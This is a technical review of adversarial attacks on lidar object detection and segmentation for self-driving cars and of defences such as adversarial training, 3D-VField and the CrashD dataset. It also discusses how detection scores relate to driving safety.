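Tu, Ren and colleagues (2020), in *Physically Realizable Adversarial Examples for LiDAR Object Detection*, hid cars by placing an object on the roof. They reshaped the object, which is at most 1.4 m across and 1 m high, until the detector lost confidence in its boxes for the car underneath. (Lehner and colleagues later reused the same loss for 3D-VField.) In simulated scans, a single shape used for all cars hid 77.3% of the KITTI cars that PIXOR, a detector that predicts boxes in a bird's-eye view, had found without it.

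They tried two defences, both of which put an object on one randomly chosen car in each training scan. The first uses random closed shapes built from 50 to 200 scattered corner points. The second starts with the same kind of shape and makes it adversarial by altering it one step after every detector update, so that the car becomes harder to detect. A full search at each update would have taken too much computation. The algorithm starts again from a new random shape every 30 steps.

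Tu and colleagues then learned a new roof object to attack each retrained detector. They also attacked the detectors with six everyday objects that had not appeared in training. The search could move the surfaces of these objects by at most 3 cm. The table gives attack success rates in per cent.

| Object on the roof | No defence | Trained with random objects | Trained with adversarial objects |
|---|---|---|---|
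| Free shape | 77.3 | 14.4 | 10.8 |
| Couch | 68.6 | 12.4 | 5.6 |
| Canoe | 59.5 | 19.6 | 18.7 |
| Cabinet | 54.1 | 7.3 | 5.3 |
| Table | 48.0 | 11.5 | 4.9 |
| Bike | 32.4 | 14.0 | 11.4 |
| Chair | 23.3 | 6.6 | 6.3 |

Against the free shape, random objects achieved 95% of the reduction that adversarial ones did. The 3.6-point gap is smaller than the difference between two undefended PIXOR models trained from different random starts (77.3% and 72.1%). Adversarial objects did better in every row, but all the rows compare the same two trained models. Neither defence greatly reduced accuracy on unaltered KITTI scans, where AP was 74.37 without a defence, 74.92 with random objects and 73.97 with adversarial ones.

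Training with random objects probably worked so well because KITTI contains few cars with anything on the roof. Even an unaltered couch hid 23.3% of cars from the undefended detector. Zhang, Hou and Yuan likewise attribute the success of roof attacks to a lack of relevant training data. The canoe remained the most effective object after both defences, perhaps because it is 3.5 m long and few of the random shapes would have been that large.

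The tests with everyday objects show that the defence carries over to new shapes, but only for objects on a vehicle's roof. Tu and colleagues tested the defences only on PIXOR. They suggest that full adversarial training might stop the 5–20% of attacks that still succeed.

### Vector fields as a defence

Lehner and colleagues tested 3D-VField as a defence against the kind of deformation it produces. They trained PointPillars on deformed cars, then learned new vector fields to attack the trained detector. The table gives the attack success rate on KITTI in per cent.

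| Detector | Ordinary training | Trained on unlearned deformations | Trained on learned fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| PointPillars | 63.4 | 60.0 | 21.8 |
| SECOND | 54.9 | 52.5 | 18.3 |
| Part-A² | 50.5 | 47.4 | 18.7 |

Learned fields cut the attack's success by about two-thirds. The figures for SECOND and Part-A² may overstate the protection, because the attack on them used fields learned against the defended PointPillars. An attacker who learned fields against either detector directly might do better.

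Unlearned deformations hardly helped, whereas random roof objects had given nearly full protection. These results need not conflict, because the roof objects were large and the deformations may have been as small as 1 cm.

A large gain in protection can come with only a small gain in generalisation. The same training cut the attack's success against SECOND from 54.9% to 18.3% but raised the detector's AP on Waymo by only about 1 point.

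Besides removing a random 10% of the points on KITTI's cars, the test mentioned earlier, Lehner and colleagues also removed 5% and added 5% or 10%. These are the AP scores for PointPillars:

| Training | 10% removed | 5% removed | Unchanged | 5% added | 10% added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 70.51 | 70.88 | 77.11 | 67.36 | 65.27 |
| With vector fields | 71.45 | 71.75 | 77.13 | 69.57 | 65.86 |

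The fields recover 0.6 to 2.2 points, a small part of each loss. Lehner and colleagues suggest that added lidar points do more damage because they ignore occlusion, which makes the scan unlike any real one.

Nobody chose these points to do harm, so the test measures tolerance of noise. Removing a random 10% of a car's points lowers the ordinary detector's AP by less than 7 points, but removing a carefully chosen 10% makes it miss 86% of cars. Zhang, Hou and Yuan found a similar difference with PA-AUG, an augmentation that randomly drops, mixes and jitters parts of objects. Earlier work had found it useful on corrupted scans, but under Zhang, Hou and Yuan's point-shifting attack, eight detectors kept 47.3% of their usual score on average without it and 47.9% with it.

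### Adversarial training on eight detectors

The same study is the broadest test of adversarial training for lidar detectors among those discussed here. It trained eight detectors on KITTI against three attacks. The first shifts points by up to 10 cm, the second removes the 2% of points that matter most, and the third adds 164 points near where the detector is most sensitive. The training examples for the first attack shifted points by at most 5 cm.

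Zhang, Hou and Yuan also propose a balanced version of adversarial training, which learns from unaltered and attacked scans together and gives more weight to whichever currently has the higher loss. With $L_{\text{clean}}$ and $L_{\text{adv}}$ for the two losses, it computes

$$p_{\text{clean}} = \frac{e^{-L_{\text{clean}}}}{e^{-L_{\text{clean}}}+e^{-L_{\text{adv}}}}, \qquad \tilde w_{\text{clean}} = -(1-p_{\text{clean}})^2\log p_{\text{clean}} + 0.5$$

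and likewise for attacked scans, then rescales the two weights to add up to 1. If the losses are 1 on unaltered scans and 2 on attacked ones, the weights are 0.30 and 0.70. The constant 0.5 keeps either weight from falling close to zero.

The table averages their AP scores across the eight detectors. Each score is already a mean over cars, pedestrians and cyclists. Each row uses the same kind of attack for training and testing.

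| Attack | Unaltered scans: ordinary / adversarial / balanced | Attacked scans: ordinary / adversarial / balanced |
|---|---|---|
| Points shifted | 72.1 / 70.2 / 72.4 | 34.5 / 63.3 / 61.7 |
| Points removed | 72.1 / 72.7 / 74.3 | 45.0 / 51.2 / 51.3 |
| Points added | 72.1 / 62.9 / 69.1 | 61.4 / 60.3 / 65.0 |

The loss in ordinary accuracy depends on the attack and the detector. Training on shifted points lowered scores by 1.9 points on average and by up to 4.3, though PV-RCNN gained 2.3. Training on removed points did not lower scores on average. Training on added points halved the ordinary scores of 3DSSD and PointRCNN, the two detectors that work directly on points, and hardly affected the other six. The balanced version mostly avoids these losses while keeping nearly all of the protection.

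The large gain against shifted points is partly suspect, because an attack should not make cars easier to find. After adversarial training, SECOND scored 85.0 on attacked scans and only 65.6 on unaltered ones, and two other detectors also scored higher on attacked scans. A likely explanation is that the attack computes its shifts from the true boxes, so the detector learns to recognise the boxes from the pattern of shifts. To save time, Zhang, Hou and Yuan used a single step to create each training example, which probably makes the pattern more regular. If the detectors did learn the pattern, the scores overstate how well they would resist an attack with a different one.

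They also found that detectors trained with the balanced version consistently did better than ordinary ones on KITTI scans with simulated snow, missing beams, jitter, missing parts of objects and interference from other lidars. Training against attacks can therefore help with some natural disturbances, but these tests didn't involve a new place or a real change of sensor.

Adversarial training has also worked in localisation, where a vehicle finds its position by matching lidar scans. *DisorientLiDAR* (2025) describes an attack that hides the regions most useful for matching. Training on 1,000 attacked samples brought one matching model's success rate close to its pre-attack level. For another model, 200 samples were enough to bring position and rotation errors close to normal. Training and testing again used the same attack.

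### Attacks not used in training

The closest thing to a direct test on an unseen attack used cameras rather than lidar. *SABER* (2025) further trained a camera-based 3D detector after replacing 10% of its training images with versions whose pixels an attack had slightly changed. A 3D object designed to fool the original detector still fooled the new one. The further training made only two passes through the data, so a stronger defence might have held up better.

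The evidence for lidar is indirect. *Comprehensive Robustness Analysis of LiDAR-based 3D Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (Chandorkar, Krink and colleagues, 2026) compared two older detectors, PointPillars and CenterPoint, with two newer ones, PillarNeSt and FocalFormer3D. The table shows what percentage of its AP for cars each detector lost on nuScenes.

| Detector | Points shifted | Points added | Points removed |
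|---|---|---|---|
| PointPillars | 10.0 | 85.4 | 25.9 |
| PillarNeSt | 20.2 | 32.2 | 24.6 |
| CenterPoint | 65.5 | 3.9 | 15.1 |
| FocalFormer3D | 38.9 | 7.8 | 20.6 |

The detectors that best withstand shifted points suffer most from added ones, and vice versa. These differences come from the detectors' design, not from adversarial training, but they show that resistance to one attack is a poor guide to resistance to another. Results can differ even between attacks of the same general kind. PointPillars is the most resistant of the four detectors here to shifted points, but it was the most fragile of the eight that Zhang, Hou and Yuan attacked with shifts on KITTI.

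Chandorkar and colleagues conclude that recent detectors are as vulnerable as older ones. In most cases, the attacks reduced detection of pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists more than detection of cars, and FocalFormer3D lost 81.5% of its AP for these smaller classes when points were shifted. But LiDAttack, the only attack they tried that needs no access to the model's internals, rarely reduced any detector's AP by more than 2.6%. They recommend adversarial augmentation as a remedy, but they tested only detectors trained without it.

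An attacker can also interfere with the sensor itself, by timing laser pulses so that the lidar records a car that isn't there. *ATLAS* (Zhang, Panse and colleagues, 2026) simulated this on Waymo for nine detectors, using points recorded from real cars and removing any points the phantom car would hide. It also simulated lasers that suppress the real returns from a car. When the phantom had 500 to 1,000 points and a fixed place in the world, CenterPoint, the weakest detector on ordinary scans, reported it in 32% of cases, while MSF-8f, one of the strongest, reported it in 54%. But when returns were suppressed across a 60° sector, CenterPoint missed 77% of the targeted cars, compared with 50% for PTT, the strongest detector on ordinary scans.

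*ATLAS* argues that the detector is vulnerable to phantom objects because of a common augmentation, which pastes labelled objects into training scans. Pasted cars often ignore occlusion, much like injected points, and the detector learns to accept them. A direct test would train the same detector with and without pasted objects. The paper instead bases its argument on a memory module that compares each scan with its predicted contents. The module made the detector slightly better at finding hidden cars but more likely to report phantoms in five of six settings, so the paper concludes that memory is not the main problem.

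If the explanation is right, an augmentation that raises ordinary accuracy can also make an attack easier. Lehner and colleagues added their fields to a standard recipe that includes pasted objects. The fields are unlikely to fix this, because every deformed shape in training is a real car, so the detector isn't trained to reject fake ones. The same goes for cars with objects on their roofs.

Published tests of adversarial training as a defence for lidar segmentation are hard to find, and new kinds of attack keep appearing. *Adversarially Guided Diffusion for LiDAR Range Image Synthesis* (2026) uses a generative model to produce whole scans that raise a segmentation model's loss, rather than moving, adding or removing a limited number of points in a recorded scan. Training on cars whose points have been moved by at most 30 cm covers very little of what such a generator can produce.

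## Does it reduce the failures that matter for safety?

In a simulated car park, a detector trained with adversarial augmentation missed fewer damaged and unusual cars, made fewer false detections and placed its bounding boxes more accurately. But the same kind of training made a segmentation model much worse at recognising bicycles. The experiments measured detection and segmentation, not driving, so it is still unknown whether a vehicle would crash less often.

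### Which errors endanger people

If a perception model misses a pedestrian, the vehicle may hit them. If it reports an object that isn't there, the vehicle may brake hard and be hit from behind. A badly placed bounding box can leave too little room for passing or stopping, and a wrong class can lead to a wrong prediction of where an object will go next. In *No Thing, Nothing*, Park and colleagues consider mistaking a road user for background especially dangerous, because the planner (the software that chooses the vehicle's path) then doesn't allow for the road user moving. They cite a May 2016 crash in which a driver-assistance system that used a camera and radar, not lidar, mistook the white side of a trailer for sky.

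AP ignores most of these differences, as the survey *3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving* (2022) points out. Two detectors that each find 99 of 100 cars can have the same AP even if one misses a parked car 60 m behind the vehicle and the other misses a car that has stopped in front of it.

IoU also ignores the direction of an error. If a box for a 4 m car sits 80 cm too far forward or back, the IoU is 3.2/4.8 = 0.67 either way. A box that is too close makes a vehicle approaching the car from behind brake early, while one that is too far away may make it brake too late. *Rethink 3D Object Detection from Physical World* (2025) proposes a version of AP that rejects a box if its nearest surface is further away than the real one by more than a set margin. Height errors matter much less on the road, but a box 27 cm too high on a car 1.5 m tall also fails the 0.7 threshold.

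In segmentation, mIoU doesn't distinguish between missing some points on every object and missing whole objects. For example, a scene might contain ten pedestrians with 100 points each. One model labels 70 points correctly on every pedestrian, so all ten are easy to spot. Another labels seven pedestrians perfectly and misses the other three entirely. If neither model labels anything else as a person, both have an IoU of 0.7 for people.

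### A test with damaged and rare cars

Lehner and colleagues built a dataset called CrashD to test detectors on cars that look different from those in their training data. It contains 46,936 simulated cars in 15,340 scenes. About half are ordinary modern cars from 12 models. The rest are rare types from 7 models, including old cars from three continents and a wedge-shaped sports car. Half of each group is damaged.

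They damaged the cars in a driving simulator with realistic physics, where another vehicle hit each car on the front, rear or side at one of three intensities. They then placed between one and five damaged cars in an empty car park, 10 to 40 m from a simulated lidar modelled on KITTI's, with the damage facing the sensor. They then repaired the cars and scanned them again in the same places, so any difference in AP between the two sets of scans comes from the damage.

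The table gives AP at an IoU threshold of 0.7 for detectors trained on KITTI, without and with the vector fields of 3D-VField.

| Cars in CrashD | PointPillars, without → with fields | Part-A², without → with fields |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, undamaged | 65.20 → 67.95 | 83.05 → 88.80 |
| Ordinary, damaged | 43.67 → 52.87 | 63.25 → 73.80 |
| Rare, undamaged | 34.14 → 43.40 | 74.03 → 81.10 |
| Rare, damaged | 22.48 → 30.37 | 52.33 → 61.34 |

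The fields improved every score, raising SECOND's by 3 to 6 points, but the choice of detector mattered more, as it did on Waymo. Part-A² without the fields scored 22 points higher on rare, damaged cars than PointPillars with them.

The fields made PointPillars less sensitive to damage on ordinary cars, where damage lowers AP by 15.1 points instead of 21.5. On rare cars, damage lowers AP slightly more with the fields than without them (13.0 points against 11.7), because undamaged rare cars gained more than damaged ones. In the most severe side-on crashes of rare cars, AP also rose less for the wrecks (from 15.4 to 22.1) than for the same cars after repair (from 37.3 to 47.7). For rare cars, then, most of the benefit seems to come from better recognition of unfamiliar models, whether or not the car has crashed.

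Two other forms of adversarial augmentation helped on CrashD but not on Waymo. Training on cars with the most influential 10% of their points removed raised PointPillars' AP on rare, damaged cars from 22.48 to 28.10, and training on fields made to fool a segmentation model raised it to 28.15. Unlearned deformations, which had helped slightly on Waymo, scored 21.75 on CrashD, a little below ordinary training. Improvement on unusual simulated cars is therefore weak evidence of improvement on real foreign streets, and vice versa.

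Statistical normalisation, here to the average car size in CrashD, helped much more than the fields did. It raised PointPillars' AP on rare, damaged cars to 48.23, and adding the fields raised that to 76.42. The fields added 28 points with normalisation but only 8 without it. On Waymo, they had added less with normalisation than without.

The different IoU thresholds may explain this contrast. Suppose a size error or a placement error alone would lower a box's IoU to 0.68, and both together would lower it to roughly 0.68², or 0.46. Correcting either error raises the IoU to 0.68, which is enough to pass the threshold of 0.5 used on Waymo, but passing the threshold of 0.7 used on CrashD requires correcting both.

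### What the error counts mean for a vehicle

Lehner and colleagues also counted PointPillars' errors at three IoU thresholds. These are the counts for the 11,811 rare, damaged cars:

| IoU needed for a correct detection | Missed cars, without → with fields | False detections, without → with fields |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 7,123 → 5,800 | 11,778 → 6,383 |
| 0.5 | 245 → 131 | 4,900 → 714 |
| 0.1 | 87 → 7 | 4,742 → 590 |

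At an overlap (IoU) threshold of 0.7, the ordinary detector misses 60% of the cars and the augmented one misses 49%. Nearly all of the missed cars do have a box, but it fits poorly. Of the ordinary detector's 7,123 misses, 6,878 disappear when the threshold drops to 0.5. If the only error in such a box were its position, it would be off by 0.7 to 1.3 m along the length of a 4 m car, or by 0.35 to 0.67 m across the width of a 2 m wide car. A vehicle would detect the car but might pass too close to it or stop too late.

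The fields mostly reduce this kind of error. They cut misses by 1,323 at 0.7 but by only 114 at 0.5, so about nine-tenths of the improvement at 0.7 comes from better boxes on cars the detector had already found. The large gain from normalisation suggests that many of the poor boxes are the wrong size. A wrong size matters most if it moves the side of the box that faces the vehicle, and the counts don't measure how often that happens.

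A car missed at a threshold of 0.1 has practically no box, which is the most dangerous of these errors. The number of such misses fell from 87 to 7, or from 0.7% of the cars to 0.06%. But the 87 misses come from fewer than 87 wrecks. The dataset has roughly 3,840 accidents and 23,468 scans of damaged cars, so each wreck appears about six times on average, and a few hard cases could account for most of the misses. Each count also comes from a single trained detector.

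How much a miss matters depends on how long it lasts. KITTI's lidar completes ten scans a second, so a car missed in one scan may be detected in the next, before the miss causes any harm. But a car missed because of its unusual shape will have the same shape in the next scan, so the detector may keep missing it. CrashD's scenes are separate snapshots, so testing on them can't show whether misses persist.

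False detections fell even more sharply. At a threshold of 0.1, 29% of the ordinary detector's boxes matched no car, compared with 5% for the detector trained with the fields. Each of these boxes could in principle make a vehicle brake unnecessarily. The ordinary detector also produced 4,069 false detections in scenes with ordinary, undamaged cars, compared with 419 for the other detector, so the unusual cars don't seem to be the cause.

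However, most of these phantom cars might never reach the planner. On ordinary, undamaged cars, PointPillars without the fields has an AP of 98.91 at a threshold of 0.5, despite 4,077 false detections. Such a high AP is hardly possible unless nearly all the false boxes have lower confidence than the correct ones. A developer could then remove most of them by raising the confidence cut-off somewhat, and would lose few real cars. Lehner and colleagues don't state the cut-off they used for their counts. A fairer comparison would adjust the cut-offs so that both detectors missed the same number of cars, then count the phantoms.

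### What a simulated car park leaves out

CrashD contains only cars, loose parts from the crashes and flat ground. Lehner and colleagues chose an empty car park so that the test would measure only how well detectors handle new shapes. They warn against training on the dataset, because a detector could learn that anything rising from the ground is a car. Because it lacks other objects, CrashD also provides little evidence about phantom cars on real streets, where a detector can mistake a hedge, a wall or a row of bins for a car.

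In CrashD, no car blocks the lidar's view of another and the damage always faces the sensor, whereas on a road a wreck may first come into view half hidden behind a lorry. The simulated lidar also imitates the one used for training, so the test doesn't combine unusual cars with an unfamiliar sensor.

The cars in CrashD are at most 40 m away. A vehicle braking at 8 m/s² needs 48 m to stop from 100 km/h, even if it brakes immediately. To avoid hitting a wrecked car on a motorway, the vehicle has to detect it at distances that CrashD doesn't cover, where the wrecked car returns far fewer points.

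The dataset also has no pedestrians or cyclists, so, like the Waymo test, it can't show whether deforming cars makes a detector better or worse at finding people. Li, Ma and Li included pedestrians and cyclists in their re-run, but saw a clear improvement for them in only one of three transfers.

### Better for cars, worse for bicycles

Segmentation results show how deformed cars in the training data affect other classes. The table gives Cylinder3D's IoU for selected classes after training on SemanticKITTI.

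| Training | SemanticKITTI: bicycle | Waymo: bicycle | Waymo: person | Waymo: car |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 47.15 | 5.68 | 6.69 | 72.10 |
| Cars deformed, untargeted | 33.41 | 5.04 | 17.13 | 82.38 |
| Cars deformed to resemble bicycles | 54.27 | 7.11 | 23.12 | 76.14 |

The untargeted fields, which gave the best results for cars on Waymo, lowered the bicycle score on the source data by nearly 14 points. The mIoU fell only from 64.39 to 63.85, so anyone looking at the average alone would have missed the loss.

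Altered intensities can't fully explain the drop, because bicycle IoU also fell in models trained without intensity. On SemanticKITTI, it fell from 32.61 to 26.53 with fields made for segmentation and to 17.19 with fields made to fool PointPillars. The model probably isn't learning to label real bicycles as cars from deformed cars that look like bicycles, because deforming cars specifically to resemble bicycles should then do the most harm, and it had the opposite effect. Chance may also contribute, since bicycles are a small class and each score seems to come from one training run.

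Lehner and colleagues suggest that a developer could use targeted fields to reduce the worst confusions, even if another kind becomes more common. Targeting bicycles reverses the loss on the source data. On Waymo, it keeps about 40% of the gain for cars and does better for people than the untargeted fields.

It is only a partial answer, though, because the bicycle IoU rises to just 7.11 on Waymo and 1.87 on nuScenes. The developer also has to know in advance which confusion to prevent, and fixing one can worsen another. When the fields made cars resemble motorcycles, the bicycle IoU on SemanticKITTI fell to 41.63. Each of these models was trained with a single set of fields, so it is unclear whether combining several sets would protect several classes at once.

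A lower score for bicycles also doesn't by itself mean that the model misses more people on the road. SemanticKITTI labels a person riding a bicycle as "bicyclist", so its separate "bicycle" class covers only bicycles without a rider.

### People in bad weather

Learned point dropping, the adversarial method used in bad weather, has a similar weakness. *No Thing, Nothing* divides the classes into "things", which are separate objects such as cars and people, and "stuff", such as road and vegetation. On the foggy, rainy and snowy scans of SemanticSTF, a model trained with learned dropping scores 11.8 mIoU points lower on things than on stuff. It labels 22.7% of person points as natural background such as vegetation. Things are small, so losing a few points in fog changes their outline much more than it changes a road's.

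Park and colleagues keep the learned dropping and add two terms to the training. The first sorts the classes into six groups, such as vehicles, people and natural background. They average the model's features for each class in lightly jittered scans, then average those within each group, and use the results to guide the features of heavily corrupted scans. This is meant to keep errors within a group, so that a half-visible cyclist might be labelled as a pedestrian but not as a bush. The second term averages the features along each laser beam and pushes the averages for the corrupted scan towards those for the clean one.

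The mIoU rose from about 31.3 to 36.2 for thing classes but fell slightly for stuff classes, from about 43.1 to 42.5. Park and colleagues report in their supplement that the grouping alone reduced the share of person points labelled as natural background by 5.7 percentage points.

The improvement for road users is uneven, and the average for "things" also includes fences, poles and traffic signs, which make up 3 of its 11 classes. Going by the class scores that Cheong and An list, about half the gain comes from the rare and erratic motorcyclist class, whose IoU rose from 18.8 to 45.9. The IoU for people rose from 47.5 to 53.3, which is a more useful result, but the score for bicyclists fell by about 4 points. Park and colleagues looked at one such cyclist and found that the model had labelled the wrong points as a person, which they consider a minor risk. The remaining failures include people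 in very noisy scans and nearby vehicles partly hidden by droplets.

The gain also shrinks when each kind of weather is scored separately. Overall mIoU rose from 36.3 to 38.9, but the changes were +1.4 in dense fog, −0.4 in light fog, −0.1 in rain and +0.3 in snow. Rare classes may explain the difference, since each may appear in only one or two kinds of weather.

A test on nuScenes comes closer to isolating the effect of weather, because the lidar stays the same. Park and colleagues trained models on scans from clear weather and tested them on scans recorded in real rain. On object classes ("things"), learned dropping alone scored 33.2, slightly worse than ordinary training at 34.2, even though it had helped on SemanticSTF, where the sensor and the place also change. Their full method scored 35.4.

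Choosing a model by its mIoU can mean choosing one that segments people less accurately. The geometry-aware dropping of Cheong and An has a slightly higher mIoU on SemanticSTF than *No Thing, Nothing* (39.2 against 38.9), but its IoU for people is 7 points lower (46.3 against 53.3). It makes up the difference on other classes, including vegetation and terrain. A developer who cared most about pedestrians would have picked a version from Cheong and An's ablation that reached 56.0 for people but had an mIoU of only 38.0.

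### From detection scores to driving

Researchers have proposed scores that reflect what an error does to the vehicle's plans. *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics* (2020) runs the same planner twice, once with the true boxes and once with the detected ones, and measures how much its output changes. If the planner gives each possible action $a$ a probability, the difference is

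$$D = \sum_a p_{\text{true}}(a)\,\ln\frac{p_{\text{true}}(a)}{p_{\text{det}}(a)}$$

Suppose that, given the true boxes, the planner assigns a probability of 0.9 to braking and 0.1 to continuing. If the detector misses a car stopped ahead, these probabilities might change to 0.2 and 0.8, which makes $D$ = 0.9 ln 4.5 + 0.1 ln 0.125 = 1.15. If it misses a parked car far behind, the probabilities stay the same and $D$ is zero. In the paper's tests, non-experts agreed with this metric significantly more often than with standard detection scores.

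Such a score depends on the planner, which makes mistakes of its own. *Revisiting 3D Object Detection From an Egocentric Perspective* (2021) adds that a planner trained on perfect boxes may react differently from one tuned to a real perception system. It proposes a measure that needs no planner and counts a detection as correct if the error in its estimated distance stays within a set limit. On CrashD, a measure like this could show how many of the poor boxes place a car further away than it is.

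A more direct test is closed-loop simulation, in which a simulated vehicle acts on the detector's output and its actions affect what it encounters next. *On Offline Evaluation of 3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving* (2023) used this kind of simulation to check which detection scores predict good driving. The best predictor was the nuScenes Detection Score, which combines AP with several measures of box accuracy. AP-based scores, including ordinary mean AP over classes, did considerably better than a planner-based score, which measures how far the planned path is off on average. The planner-based score had a correlation of 0.78 with overall driving performance and 0.77 with the number of collisions.

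This is some reassurance that AP has a bearing on safety, but it doesn't mean that the fields' gains would carry over to driving. The nuScenes benchmark matches boxes to objects by distance rather than overlap, so its AP penalises size errors less than the AP used on CrashD. The 2023 study also casts doubt on benchmarks that strongly emphasise heading accuracy. If the fields work partly by improving heading estimates, as Lehner and colleagues suspect, that part of the gain may improve AP more than it improves driving. The study used a single planner, and a different one might be sensitive to other errors.

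More recently, *Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection* (2026) proposed a metric based on simple geometric conditions for ordinary 3D boxes, and checked it against the collision rate in closed-loop simulation. Lehner and colleagues did not evaluate 3D-VField with a planner-based score or a closed-loop test. Simulating roads with wrecks on them, using PointPillars trained with and without the fields, would show whether 114 fewer misses or 1,209 better boxes prevent any collisions.

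### Safety standards and crash records

A detector can miss an oddly shaped car even when its hardware and software have no faults. ISO 21448, an international standard for road vehicles published in 2022, covers such hazards. Developers who follow it look for conditions in which a system's intended function falls short, and show that the remaining risk is acceptable. Encountering a damaged or rare car is one such condition, so a dataset like CrashD could supply part of the evidence.

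It would be a small part, because risk depends on more than the miss rate. For perception failures, one can write

$$\text{crashes per km} = \sum_s f(s)\,m(s)\,c(s)$$

where $f(s)$ is how often per kilometre a vehicle meets situation $s$, $m(s)$ is the chance that perception fails in it, and $c(s)$ is the chance that the failure leads to a crash. CrashD gives an estimate of $m$ for lone cars in a car park. It contains no information about $f$, since half its cars are wrecks by design, and none about $c$. A method that halves $m$ for wrecks but raises it slightly for bicycles could increase the total, because vehicles meet bicycles far more often.

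Unlike detection benchmarks, crash reports filed with regulators record actual collisions. To link these reports to adversarial augmentation, an investigator would need to know how the developer trained the perception model in each version of the software. Even then, a developer may change the detector, planner and maps between versions, so a lower crash rate wouldn't show which change was responsible.
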